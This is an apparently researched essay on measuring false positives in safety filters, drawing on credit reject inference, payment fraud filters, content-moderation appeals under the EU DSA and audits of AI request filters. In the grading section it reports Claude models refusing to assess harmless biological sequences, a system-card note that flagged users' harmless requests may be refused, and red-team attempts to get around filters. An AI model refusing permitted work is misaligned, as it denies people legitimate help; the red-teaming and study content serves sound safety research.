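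Letting 5% of all payments through is wasteful, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud. Stripe let through a larger share of payments just above the threshold, where it was least sure, and very few with the highest scores. This saves money but makes the estimates less stable. If the company releases one in 10,000 payments at the highest scores, that payment counts as 10,000 in the calculation. Manapat showed a chart of Stripe's estimated accuracy over a rolling 90-day window, and the estimate jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the window.

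A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, and treating those attempts as ten separate cases would make the estimate look more certain than it is. Manapat recommended either letting through or blocking every attempt in a session.

Manapat didn't give Stripe's losses, but he suggested thinking of the cost as a monthly budget for fraud it lets through on purpose, such as $10,000. If the average fraud cost $50 and 80% of the exceptions were fraudulent, that budget would cover about 250 exceptions, enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. That budget seems cheap for a large payments company, and the same exceptions can test any number of new classifiers and thresholds. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe, Senthil Nathan lists measuring performance and obtaining training data as the method's two purposes.

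The talks don't give the real precision, but Stripe has since published a figure that puts a rough limit on it. Stripe's *How we built it* says its filter, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds, and Radar would wrongly block about 999 legitimate payments. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be wrong. If it caught only half of the fraud, about two-thirds would be wrong. Stripe gives the fraud rate only as an order of magnitude, so the true share of wrong blocks could be quite different.

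### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have mostly tried to make up for the missing outcomes without lending to people they would normally refuse. In reject inference, they estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, then train on those estimates as well as on real outcomes. The simplest version assumes that all refused applicants would have defaulted. Another trains a classifier on accepted borrowers and uses its predictions for refused applicants as labels. Parcelling, a more cautious version, sorts refused applicants into bands by score and assumes a default rate for each band, usually higher than the rate among accepted borrowers with the same scores.

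*Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some experts think these methods give moderate improvements, while others attribute any benefit to chance.

The data alone often can't show how many declined applicants would have defaulted. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Of those accepted, 169 defaulted. The default rate among all applicants would be 1.7% if every refused applicant would have repaid, and 61% if none would have. The paper concludes that the records don't identify what reject inference is supposed to correct. Its author had helped write an earlier reject-inference analysis of the same records.

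The records of refused applicants and accepted borrowers may not be comparable. *Hidden Tails* notes that LendingClub recorded the amount refused applicants asked for, but for accepted borrowers it recorded the amount of the loan, which its credit department had sometimes reduced. A model trained on both could produce different risk estimates for the two groups because of how the amounts were recorded.

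### Loans granted at random

In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues could check the guesses against real outcomes because the lender Monedo gave them records of small loans in Spain, including 1,967 it had approved at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used a sample of the same size and describes the customers in it as having received a loan "without scoring".

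| | Accepted as usual | Refused | Approved at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 39,579 | 18,047 | 1,967 |
| Borrowers at least three months behind on payments | 39% | Unknown | 66% |

A lender that judged all applicants by those it had accepted would have badly underestimated the risk of the rest. The sample also gives a rough estimate of how many refusals were mistakes. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%, so the records evidently leave out many refusals. At those rates, if 66% of all applicants and 39% of accepted ones would fall behind, then 73% to 84% of refused applicants would have fallen behind and the other 16% to 27% would have repaid.

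This knowledge was expensive. About 1,300 of the 1,967 borrowers fell behind, roughly 530 more than would have if Monedo had made the same number of loans to people who passed its usual screening.

Kozodoi and colleagues then trained classifiers with nine ways of correcting for the missing outcomes and tested them on the random loans. Only four of the nine ranked better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. The table shows some of the results, averaged over policies that accept between 20% and 40% of applicants:

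| How the classifier treated refused applicants | Bad loans per 1,000 granted |
|---|---|
| Assumed that all would default | 314 |
| Ignored them | 239 |
| Parcelling | 240 |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 221 |

Treating every refusal as correct gave the worst result. A safety filter's developer makes the same assumption if it counts every uncontested flag as a prohibited request.

The best method excluded refused applicants who were too unlike any accepted borrower to label reliably, and those so similar that they would add little. A simple model then labelled only the applicants whose outcomes it could predict most confidently, and a more powerful model trained on the enlarged data. Excluding applicants accounted for the largest part of the gain. In simulations, though, the method recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to missing outcomes, and Kozodoi and colleagues conclude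 that reject inference has "modest potential".

Guesses were much more useful for measuring a classifier than for training one. Kozodoi and colleagues took each refused applicant's probability of default from an earlier score, drew a random outcome from it, and calculated the classifier's accuracy over accepted and refused applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. When they compared the estimates with the random loans, the typical error in the ranking score was 0.011, compared with 0.123 for estimates from accepted borrowers alone. They estimate that using this method to choose an acceptance rate could raise profits by about 8%.

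The method relies on the old scores being roughly right for people the lender refused. In simulations, it still beat testing on accepted borrowers even when the scores were badly distorted. But a lender can't know how well it works on real applicants without some loans like Monedo's.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) suggest that such a sample can be small. In their experiments, approving 2% to 5% of refused applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. They also found that overall accuracy was misleading, because it was highest when none of these applicants were approved, even though approving some improved later refusals. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) proposes a way to explore every group of applicants while limiting the expected share of approvals that turn out badly.

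### Old guesses in a new fraud filter

Fraud teams are now trying reject inference too. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 2.06 million labelled payments at eBay and 3.91 million that an older system had blocked. They asked a language model to write a rule that would reward a new filter for handling the blocked payments well.

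They expected the rule to compare the old system's risk scores with those of the newest model, since a high old score and a low new one might indicate a mistaken block. The language model computed the old scores but didn't use them in its rule, which relied on the newest model's score and the type of buyer. The rule therefore treated a block as correct when the newest model's risk score was high enough.

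With the threshold set to catch 80% of fraud by value, 55.2% of the money the new filter blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50.4% for a version trained only on labelled payments and 47.1% for the system in use. When Qu and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of fraud and looked at each month separately, the version trained only on labelled payments did better than the new filter in three of the four months.

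These scores require known outcomes, so they don't measure the filter's accuracy on payments that the old system blocked. If both systems wrongly flag the same honest customers, training on the new system's guesses will repeat the mistake. Qu and colleagues warn against treating the guesses as true labels, and say that any deployment should include human review and a way for customers to seek redress. They told the language model that the old system had blocked too many buyers who returned after a long absence, so eBay evidently had some evidence about that group from another source.

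### Asking the customer

The cardholder is the best source of evidence about a declined payment, because they usually know whether it was theirs. When a bank doesn't explain a decline, many cardholders use another card, and the bank doesn't learn whether the payment was legitimate.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Javelin's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* found that mistaken fraud declines affected 6.7% of consumers in 2017. Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives*, which the fraud-prevention company Riskified sponsored, put the figure for another year at 15% of cardholders. In a J.D. Power survey of 40,197 US consumers, which Payments Dive reported, a fifth said that a bank had declined their debit card over fraud in the past year, but that includes correct declines. Surveys like these also miss fraud declines that customers wrongly blame on a low balance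 or a broken terminal.

Good evidence about customers who leave without complaining is even scarcer. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* cites a finding by the payments company Fiserv that the number of active cards fell by 20% among those with two or more false declines. Fiserv has a commercial interest in the subject, and cards with repeated false declines may differ from other cards in additional ways. But companies can see when people stop using a card, so the figure points to a signal they can watch without waiting for complaints.

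Messaging the customer can give the bank a label for a declined purchase within minutes. In an example from FICO's *Proactive Customer Communication for Fraud Prevention*, a customer buys expensive earrings, and the bank flags the purchase as unusual and automatically texts the customer to verify it. If the customer confirms the purchase, the bank has found a false positive and can let it go ahead, and if the customer says no, the bank has confirmed a fraud.

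A customer's reply can reveal either a fraud or a legitimate purchase, so these labels avoid the main weakness of appeals, which come mostly from people with a legitimate case. Among customers who answer, the bank can measure its precision directly. The remaining bias comes from those who don't answer, because the bank can't distinguish a traveller with no signal from someone who ignored a text about a fraud.

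Stripe also uses "soft blocks", in which it asks the customer for extra authentication instead of refusing the payment (Web Directions, *Stripe’s Payments Foundation Model*). A customer who passes can complete the purchase, and a later dispute, or the lack of one, shows whether allowing the purchase was right. A failed check is harder to interpret because honest customers sometimes give up.

Confirmation messages work well for payments because the bank can usually reach the real cardholder separately from the thief. An AI service has no such second person to ask. Even if it checked a user's profession through an outside source, the user could still have a harmful purpose.

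## Content moderation: removals, hidden demotion and appeals

Social media posts have readers other than the author, so if a platform secretly hides one, a friend may tell the author it is missing. Platforms also remove posts openly and let authors object. Since 2023, European law has required large platforms to explain these decisions and report how many appeals they receive. The public record of appeals against moderation is therefore much fuller than anything AI companies have published about their safety filters.

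### What authors and platforms learn

When a platform removes a post and notifies the author, the author knows which post it removed and usually why. The author can appeal, and if a reviewer agrees, the platform has a confirmed false positive.

A platform can also hide a post from everyone except its author. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*, an essay by Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), describes a patent that Meta filed in 2011 for doing this with comments, which still appear in their usual place to the people who wrote them. A Meta spokesperson told Nicholas that the company's patents don't necessarily cover technology in its products.

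Demotion leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people, for example by keeping it out of search results or recommendations. Gillespie (2022) writes in *Do Not Recommend* that YouTube and Facebook acknowledge the practice most clearly and call it a "borderline content" policy. Critics often call demotion shadowbanning, but people also use that word for hiding a post from everyone except its author.

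| Treatment | What the author sees | Can the author appeal? | What the platform can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal with notice | The post is gone, usually with a reason | Yes, if the platform accepts appeals | The author's side of the case |
| Removal hidden from the author | The post looks normal | Only after finding out some other way | Nothing from the author or from readers |
| Demotion without notice | The post is up but may get fewer views | Only after guessing | Reactions from the remaining readers |
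| Demotion with notice | The post is up, with a label or message | Yes, if the platform accepts appeals | The author's side and the remaining readers' reactions |

Demotion has one advantage over removal, which is that some readers can still respond to the post. A post shown to a fifth of its usual audience still gets roughly a fifth of the usual likes, replies and reports, whereas a deleted post gets none. If no reader reports a demoted post, it may have been harmless, but this is weak evidence because readers can enjoy a post that breaks the rules.

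Demoting a post without telling its author closely resembles secretly lowering the quality of an AI service's output, except that the author can ask other people whether they saw the post.

### YouTube's second quarter of 2020

In early 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home. Normally YouTube's filters send suspicious videos to reviewers, who clear millions of them each quarter, and the reviewers' decisions help train the filters. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either remove only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check or let the filters remove more videos on their own.

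YouTube chose to let the filters remove more videos, knowing that they would take down some permitted ones, and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 in the first quarter to 921,000 in the second, and also gives the numbers of appeals. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the total removals. The other figures in the table follow from these and from YouTube's statement that a quarter of first-quarter appeals succeeded.

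| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 1.9 times |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 2 times |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | 161,000 | 4 times |
| Appeals without reinstatement | About 125,000 | 164,000 | 1.3 times |
| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 27 | 29 | 1.05 times |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 | 2 times |

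Authors were hardly more likely to appeal a removal than before, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. This suggests the filters had become less accurate, since a greater willingness to appeal would not by itself have raised the success rate. More lenient reviewers could also explain some of the increase.

The appeals may understate the rise in errors. YouTube stopped issuing strikes, which can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for most videos that it removed without human review. This protected people from the filters' mistakes, but it also gave them one less reason to appeal.

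At least 161,000 removals were wrong, or 1.4% of the total. If the filters had been wrong as often about unappealed videos as about appealed ones, the number would be about 5.6 million. But people choose which removals to appeal, so the appeals are a biased sample.

YouTube had expected more mistakes and assigned extra staff to appeals in advance. It also said that as reviewers returned to work, it was sending them where they would have the greatest effect. In September 2020 the Financial Times reported that YouTube was again relying more on human moderators because its automated systems had removed too much. The appeals showed that the problem YouTube had expected had grown, and they led it to restore 161,000 videos.

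Early in the pandemic, YouTube also said it would be more cautious about what it promoted in search results, on its home page and in recommendations. This could have reduced the audience for many harmless videos. YouTube's published appeal total covers only video removals, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, so there are no comparable figures for videos it promoted less. Outsiders can therefore estimate how the increase in removals affected errors, but not how the more cautious promotion did.

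### What an explanation changes

Explaining a removal can also change what users post next. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used regression models on a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to relate removal explanations to users' later posts and removals. Explanations lowered the odds that moderators would remove a user's future posts, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

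Communities that explain their decisions may also differ in other ways that reduce removals, so we can't be certain from the models that the explanations caused the improvement. Fewer removals could mean that authors have learned the rules, or that some have stopped posting about a permitted subject because a moderator wrongly removed one of their posts. In the second case, false positives fall even though nobody has corrected the rule that caused them.

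Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed their posts (*"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"*, 2019). Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. Users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair. Explanations might therefore make appeals more informative by discouraging appeals from people whose posts broke the rules. But a confident explanation could persuade someone to accept a false positive.

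### Europe's duty to explain

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to an explanation and two ways to object. Article 17 requires a platform to send the author a "statement of reasons" when it removes, demotes or otherwise restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement includes the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and the facts and circumstances behind the decision. Anthropic's notices give users less information than this.

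Article 17 makes an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, roughly meaning spam, which platforms may remove or demote without telling the sender. But a filter is used to identify spam, and if it misclassifies a small shop's announcements, the shop gets no statement of reasons. The shop was entitled to one because its posts weren't deceptive, but it can't assert that right until it discovers the restriction.

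Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't rely solely on automated systems to decide the complaint. Under Article 21, they can take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision isn't binding. Eleven such bodies now operate. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that all of them are currently free for users. The platform pays whether it wins or loses. The paper argues that this arrangement encourages the bodies to handle more cases instead of handling them well.

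A right to appeal doesn't guarantee that the appeal contains useful information. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made promises by their owner, Meta, legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

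Without those options, a user who appeals is mostly asking Meta to look at the same post again. A second look can correct an obvious mistake, such as a filter flagging a sculpture as pornography. It's much less useful when the post looks bad out of context and only the author can explain it, as with the pharmacist's question about a toxin.

### How often platforms reverse their decisions

The European Commission counted 165 million contested decisions over two years of the DSA, about 30% of which were reversed. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analyses newer reports for the second half of 2025. Large platforms published outcomes for 45.3 million complaints decided in those six months, and at least partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without outcomes.

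The rates differ enormously between services:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". It's a poor estimate of the real error rate, because it depends on who complains and how strictly the platform reviews its own decisions. SHEIN sells clothes and other goods, so its complaints probably concern quite different decisions from YouTube's. YouTube's 9.6% also doesn't show that its filters have improved since 2020, when half of appeals succeeded, because the older figure covers only removed videos and the newer one comes from European reports with different definitions.

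Platforms can also discourage complaints by suspending users who file unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months, 1.52 million of them on YouTube. Some limit is reasonable, since automated complaints could overwhelm reviewers. But a user who has lost one appeal may decide that a second isn't worth the risk of suspension, even if the platform has made an obvious mistake.

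#### Outside reviewers

Very few disputes reach an outside body. Maynard found 14,989 in the second half of 2025, and platforms lost 85.5% of those the bodies decided. Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that 72% of its decisions in the year to March 2026 were defaults, in which it ruled for the user because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Counting defaults, platforms lost 88% of its cases, but its staff disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where they could examine the content. Defaults probably account for much of Maynard's figure too.

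Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 post removals it could examine. The share was 35% for account suspensions, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. If platforms supply content more readily when they expect to win, these figures could overstate their accuracy.

The centre overturned decisions most often when users complained that a platform had left a harmful post up, disagreeing with the platform in 63% of more than 2,100 such cases. For example, a campaign group submitted hundreds of disputes over racist comments posted after a football match, and the centre has ruled against Meta in all 20 it has examined so far. People targeted by a post can often see it, so they have a reason to report a miss, but they rarely see the harmful content that an AI service's filter misses.

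A successful appeal may not change anything. Three civil society groups won over two-thirds of more than 1,000 disputes examined about posts that platforms had left up. Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform then followed the Centre's decision. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, also lists exchanging case information and implementing decisions among the system's main problems.

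#### The missing figures for demotion

None of these rates measures mistakes in demotion separately. Maynard's totals combine all kinds of restriction, and Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about demoted posts only in March 2026. A blank copy of the EU's reporting template, published by the trading platform eToro (2025), has separate columns for complaints about removed and demoted content, so better figures should be possible.

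The European Commission also collects platforms' statements of reasons in its public *DSA Transparency Database*. In the summer of 2026, the database contained 3.7 billion statements from the previous six months, and platforms described 42% of the decisions as fully automated. Demotion wasn't among the three most common types of restriction. Platforms may demote fewer posts than they remove, or may treat some demotions as ordinary ranking changes that need no statement.

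### Mekić v X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a PhD candidate at Leiden University, heard from other users that they couldn't find him on X. X hadn't explained why. Leiden University (2025) says this happened after Mekić posted about his newspaper article criticising a proposed European law against child abuse. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a different post, which linked to a Dutch news report containing the words "child porn". X's automated system flagged that post, and X restricted the whole account.

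When Mekić asked what had happened, X replied only that its automated systems might have triggered a temporary restriction. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the company didn't give the reason until January 2024, when it said it had wrongly associated his post with child sexual exploitation. It had lifted the restriction after finding that the post broke none of its rules.

On 5 July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X should have given Mekić a statement of reasons. The court rejected X's argument that Article 17 didn't apply because X had restricted an account rather than a specific post. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes the decision as apparently the first ruling on shadowbanning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the DSA. The court also ordered X to give Mekić access to information about how it had processed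 his personal data, with a €4,000 penalty if it didn't comply. An appeal hearing took place in March 2025.

Mekić's persistence exposed one false positive, but the filter probably produced others. A filter that reacts to "child porn" in a link would also flag other people who shared the same article, including journalists and child protection workers. If X had told each of them, a reviewer could have seen several similar complaints within days. Because X did not, the people most likely to discover the restriction were those whose followers noticed their absence.

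X had already made some of its restrictions visible. In April 2023 the company, then called Twitter, announced that it would label posts whose reach it had limited for hateful conduct. Authors could send feedback if they thought a label was wrong, though Twitter didn't promise to reply or restore the post's reach. The labels applied to individual posts and at first covered only hateful conduct, so a restriction like Mekić's could still go unlabelled.

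Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that the ruling requires platforms to explain themselves to trolls and prevents them from secretly restricting malicious users. It also reports that X claims to have notified Mekić several times. The objection has some force, since a troll who learns of a restriction can open a new account or probe for its limits. But X could have used that argument to justify its silence toward Mekić only if it already knew that its filter was right about him.

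Explanations are also useful only if they're accurate. *Trading nuance for scale*, an article in Internet Policy Review, says researchers have found inconsistencies in X's statements of reasons, in which the company claimed to moderate entirely by hand. A user who believed that claim would think a person had read and rejected the post, and might see little point in reporting a faulty keyword rule.

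### Suspicions without a restriction

As with silent rerouting, users who know that platforms secretly demote posts may suspect it when it hasn't happened. In late 2021, the Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed people in the US aged 18 to 69 who used social media at least a few times a week. In the questionnaire, which is included in *CDT Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022), the center asked whether a platform had, without telling them, blocked other people from seeing their posts or profile. It counted both those who said they knew this had happened and those who only suspected it.

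MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* reports that 9.2% of social media users thought they had been shadowbanned in the past year. The figure was 8.1% for Facebook and 4.1% for Twitter. The survey measured people's beliefs, which CDT couldn't check against the platforms' records. The questionnaire listed lower engagement (fewer likes, comments or shares) as a possible sign of shadowbanning.

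Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, tested accounts for shadowbans directly instead of asking their owners. They checked a random sample of about 25,000 US Twitter accounts several times in 2020 and 2021 and found that shadowbans were relatively rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadowbanned. In the team's project data, 6.2% of accounts were restricted at least once, close to the 4.1% of Twitter users who believed it had happened to them. But the studies covered different people and periods, and even identical rates wouldn't show that the users who suspected a restriction were the ones restricted.

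A low view count is poor evidence of demotion because the number of views varies so much anyway. Suppose a platform secretly demotes 20 of every 1,000 posts, halving their expected views. Suppose also that chance alone leaves 16% of ordinary posts with less than half their usual views, and that half of the demoted posts fall below the same level:

| | Posts | Posts with less than half the usual views |
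|---|---|---|
| Demoted | 20 | 10 |
| Not demoted | 980 | 157 |

If users complained about every post with unusually few views, the platform would receive 167 complaints, and only ten (6%) would concern a real demotion. If a fifth of the demotions were mistakes, about two of the 167 complaints would point to a false positive. If the platform sent notices, it could instead invite the users who wrote the 20 demoted posts to explain why the demotion was wrong.

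The platform can discard the 157 mistaken suspicions by checking its own records. But it learns little from the other ten complaints, because "my views fell" doesn't explain why the post was permitted. The ten demoted posts that did better produce no complaints, even if demoting them was a mistake.

Complaints also depend on who is already suspicious. Thakur, in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*, reports that people who believed a platform had shadowbanned them were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. They most often gave their political views as the reason (39%). Some of these groups may face more restrictions, but a platform that judged its filter by their complaints couldn't distinguish that from greater distrust.

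Users try to work out among themselves whether a platform has restricted them. A University of Michigan study describes members of marginalised groups doing this while several major platforms distanced themselves from shadowbanning or denied it. These denials are hard to interpret because "shadowbanning" has no agreed meaning. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that a platform can admit to moderating posts secretly and still deny shadowbanning. A user who receives a truthful denial therefore has little reason to believe it, and may keep complaining about a restriction that doesn't exist.

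Thakur accepts that platforms may sometimes need to hide a restriction to stop people from exploiting weaknesses in their moderation. CDT asks them to do so only when strictly necessary and to publish every circumstance in which they might. Such a list could prevent some false suspicions, because a poet whose post did badly could rule out a restriction that the platform uses only against spam networks. It would have helped Mekić less, because he would have had no reason to suspect that a restriction for child sexual exploitation applied to him.

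## Audits and experiments that can replace user reports

The developer of a safety filter usually still has the request that the filter flagged. A reviewer can read the request and decide whether the rules prohibit it, without anyone having to answer it. This is the strongest objection to the claim that hidden interventions prevent a developer from correcting its filter. A lender is in a much worse position, because it can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

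In the invented service, 4,000 of the 4,900 flags were wrong. Suppose the developer picks 490 flags at random and reviewers label them all correctly. They find that about 400 of the requests, or 82%, were permitted. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 490) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

Reviewing a random sample at five minutes a request takes one person about 41 hours. It yields more than twice as many confirmed false positives as the 180 reports from visible blocks, and it avoids the bias that comes from hearing only from users who complain. It also works just as well when the intervention is hidden.

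The audit should catch rare faults more often than user reports do. If a fault affects 40 toxicologists, a random tenth of the flags will include at least one of their requests 98.5% of the time, compared with an 84% chance of at least one report when blocks are visible. But the audit helps only if the reviewer recognises the toxicologist's request as legitimate.

### What the request doesn't show

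Scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic uses this example to explain why harmful and beneficial biology are hard to tell apart. A reviewer who saw only a request for help isolating the toxin would have to guess the request's purpose.

Cybersecurity has the same problem. In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, is high-risk dual use. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expects to block all high-risk dual use requests until it is better able to limit access to only those people it knows are legitimate.

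Flagging an authorised tester is correct under Anthropic's rules, so an audit against those rules would find no mistake. Reviewers can use such an audit to measure how well a filter follows its rules, but they learn less about whether the rules stop the right people, which the tester's complaint can help show.

Where the rules do permit a request made for a good reason, reviewers who can't see the reason will distort the estimate. Let w be the true share of flags that are wrong, a the share of wrong flags that reviewers recognise as wrong, and b the share of correct flags that they mistakenly call wrong. The audit then gives:

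measured share = w × a + (1 − w) × b

If w is 82%, a is 70% and b is 5%, the measured share is 58%. Reviewing all 4,900 flags would still give 58%, because a larger sample reduces only chance variation. The developer could correct the figure if it knew a and b. To estimate a, it needs flagged requests from people whose purpose it has confirmed in some other way, and user reports are one of the few sources of such requests. Reviewers could judge each reported request twice, before and after reading the user's explanation, to see how often the explanation changes their minds.

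Account information can help. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards. Such signals might show that an account belongs to a hospital, but not why a pharmacist there asked about a toxin.

Reviewers also can't see how a weakened answer affected the user. They can rerun the request without the intervention and find that the user received worse code, but they can't learn from the rerun that a research team spent three weeks on an experiment that failed because of that code.

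According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI flags a user by mistake, the main model may then refuse many of that user's harmless requests, and those refusals wouldn't appear in a sample of the filter's flags.

### Looking for misses

A random audit is much worse at finding misses. Only about one in 10,000 of the requests that the hypothetical filter lets through is prohibited, so reviewers would have to read almost half of all traffic to estimate the number of misses to within 20%. User reports don't reveal misses either. But a developer that audits only flagged requests will keep finding reasons only to loosen the filter.

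Reviewers can find more misses by sampling where misses are more common. In the filter that Cunningham and colleagues built, the lightweight first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, which let nearly all of it through. Suppose the invented service has a similar group of 50,000 requests that the first stage flagged and the second let through, and that this group contains half of the 100 misses. A sample of 10,000 from this group would contain about ten misses instead of one. This search would never find the other 50 misses, because the first stage did not flag them.

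In a 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic says it also runs more powerful classifiers after the fact to look for attempts to get around its filters. These can be slower because no user is waiting for them. The company also pays people to attack its filters. Cunningham and colleagues report about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, which turned up one serious weakness. This is good evidence that their filter was hard to beat, but it doesn't show how many prohibited requests get through in ordinary use.

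### Grading by another model

A language model could grade all 4,900 flags much faster than a person. OpenAI released two open models that classify content by reasoning from a written policy. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger one a score of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation data and 79.3% on ToxicChat, another test set. The score combines precision with the share of prohibited cases caught. According to the report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. The grader may therefore be less accurate than the filter it checks.

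Some models also refuse to grade dangerous material. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins:

| Model | Refused to assess toxins | Refused to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

These refusals can distort an audit. In the invented service, 82% of flags are wrong. Suppose a grader refused to assess prohibited and permitted requests at Opus 4.8's rates for each, and judged the rest perfectly. The developer would conclude that 95% of flags were wrong if it ignored the refusals, or 76% if it counted every refusal as a prohibited request.

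Haiku 4.5 never refused to assess a sequence, but it approved every toxin. *BioFirewall* reports a hazard-driven false-positive rate of zero for Haiku 4.5, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have thought the model was an excellent grader.

A model that grades flags has no more information about the user's purpose than a human reviewer has. It can cheaply compare thousands of weakened answers with full ones, but the comparison doesn't show what users did with the answers. The grader may also have learned the same mistakes as the filter, especially if the developer trained both from the same rules. If it repeats the filter's mistake on half of the 4,000 false positives and gets everything else right, the audit will count only 41% of flags as wrong.

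A grader built differently from the filter may share fewer of its mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores on attempted attacks were less correlated with those of a separate language model than two such models' scores were with each other. A developer could use this kind of comparison to choose a grader.

### When reviewers agree and are wrong

Developers often ask several people to label the same request and treat agreement as a sign that the label is right. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) used agreement to fill in missing labels. They studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls to investigate. If staff did not investigate a call, the county did not learn whether the child was later removed from home.

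The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict whether staff would investigate a call.
2. If the predicted chance is below 5%, treat the call as low risk, as staff would.
3. Give the investigated calls more weight if calls like them were rarely investigated.

On the county's real data, the method made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the data included few calls that staff were almost certain to dismiss. It helped on partly simulated data, but that data was constructed so that the staff's confident dismissals were correct.

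In a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues add a check on whether apparent agreement comes from many experts or only one or two. They also warn that experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, which the observed data alone can't rule out.

Reviewers of a safety filter are especially likely to share its mistakes, because the developer usually gives them the rules it used to train the filter. If those rules treat any question about purifying a plant toxin as weapons work, three reviewers may all agree with the filter when it wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, and adding a fourth who has read the same rules won't help much. Toxicologists from outside the company who judge the question without seeing the filter's verdict are more likely to notice the error.

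People may also find it harder to recognise the mistakes of a better filter. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people reviewed pairs of photographs that a face-recognition algorithm had wrongly matched. As the algorithm's threshold became stricter, reviewers more often mistook the two strangers for the same person. A stricter threshold had already removed the easy cases. If safety filters work the same way, reviewers will recognise a smaller share of false positives as the filter improves, and the audit will overstate the improvement.

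### Running a new filter without letting it act

A developer can run a new filter on live traffic and record what it would have flagged while the old filter still makes the decisions, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month. No user loses an answer because of the new filter's mistakes, so users have nothing to report.

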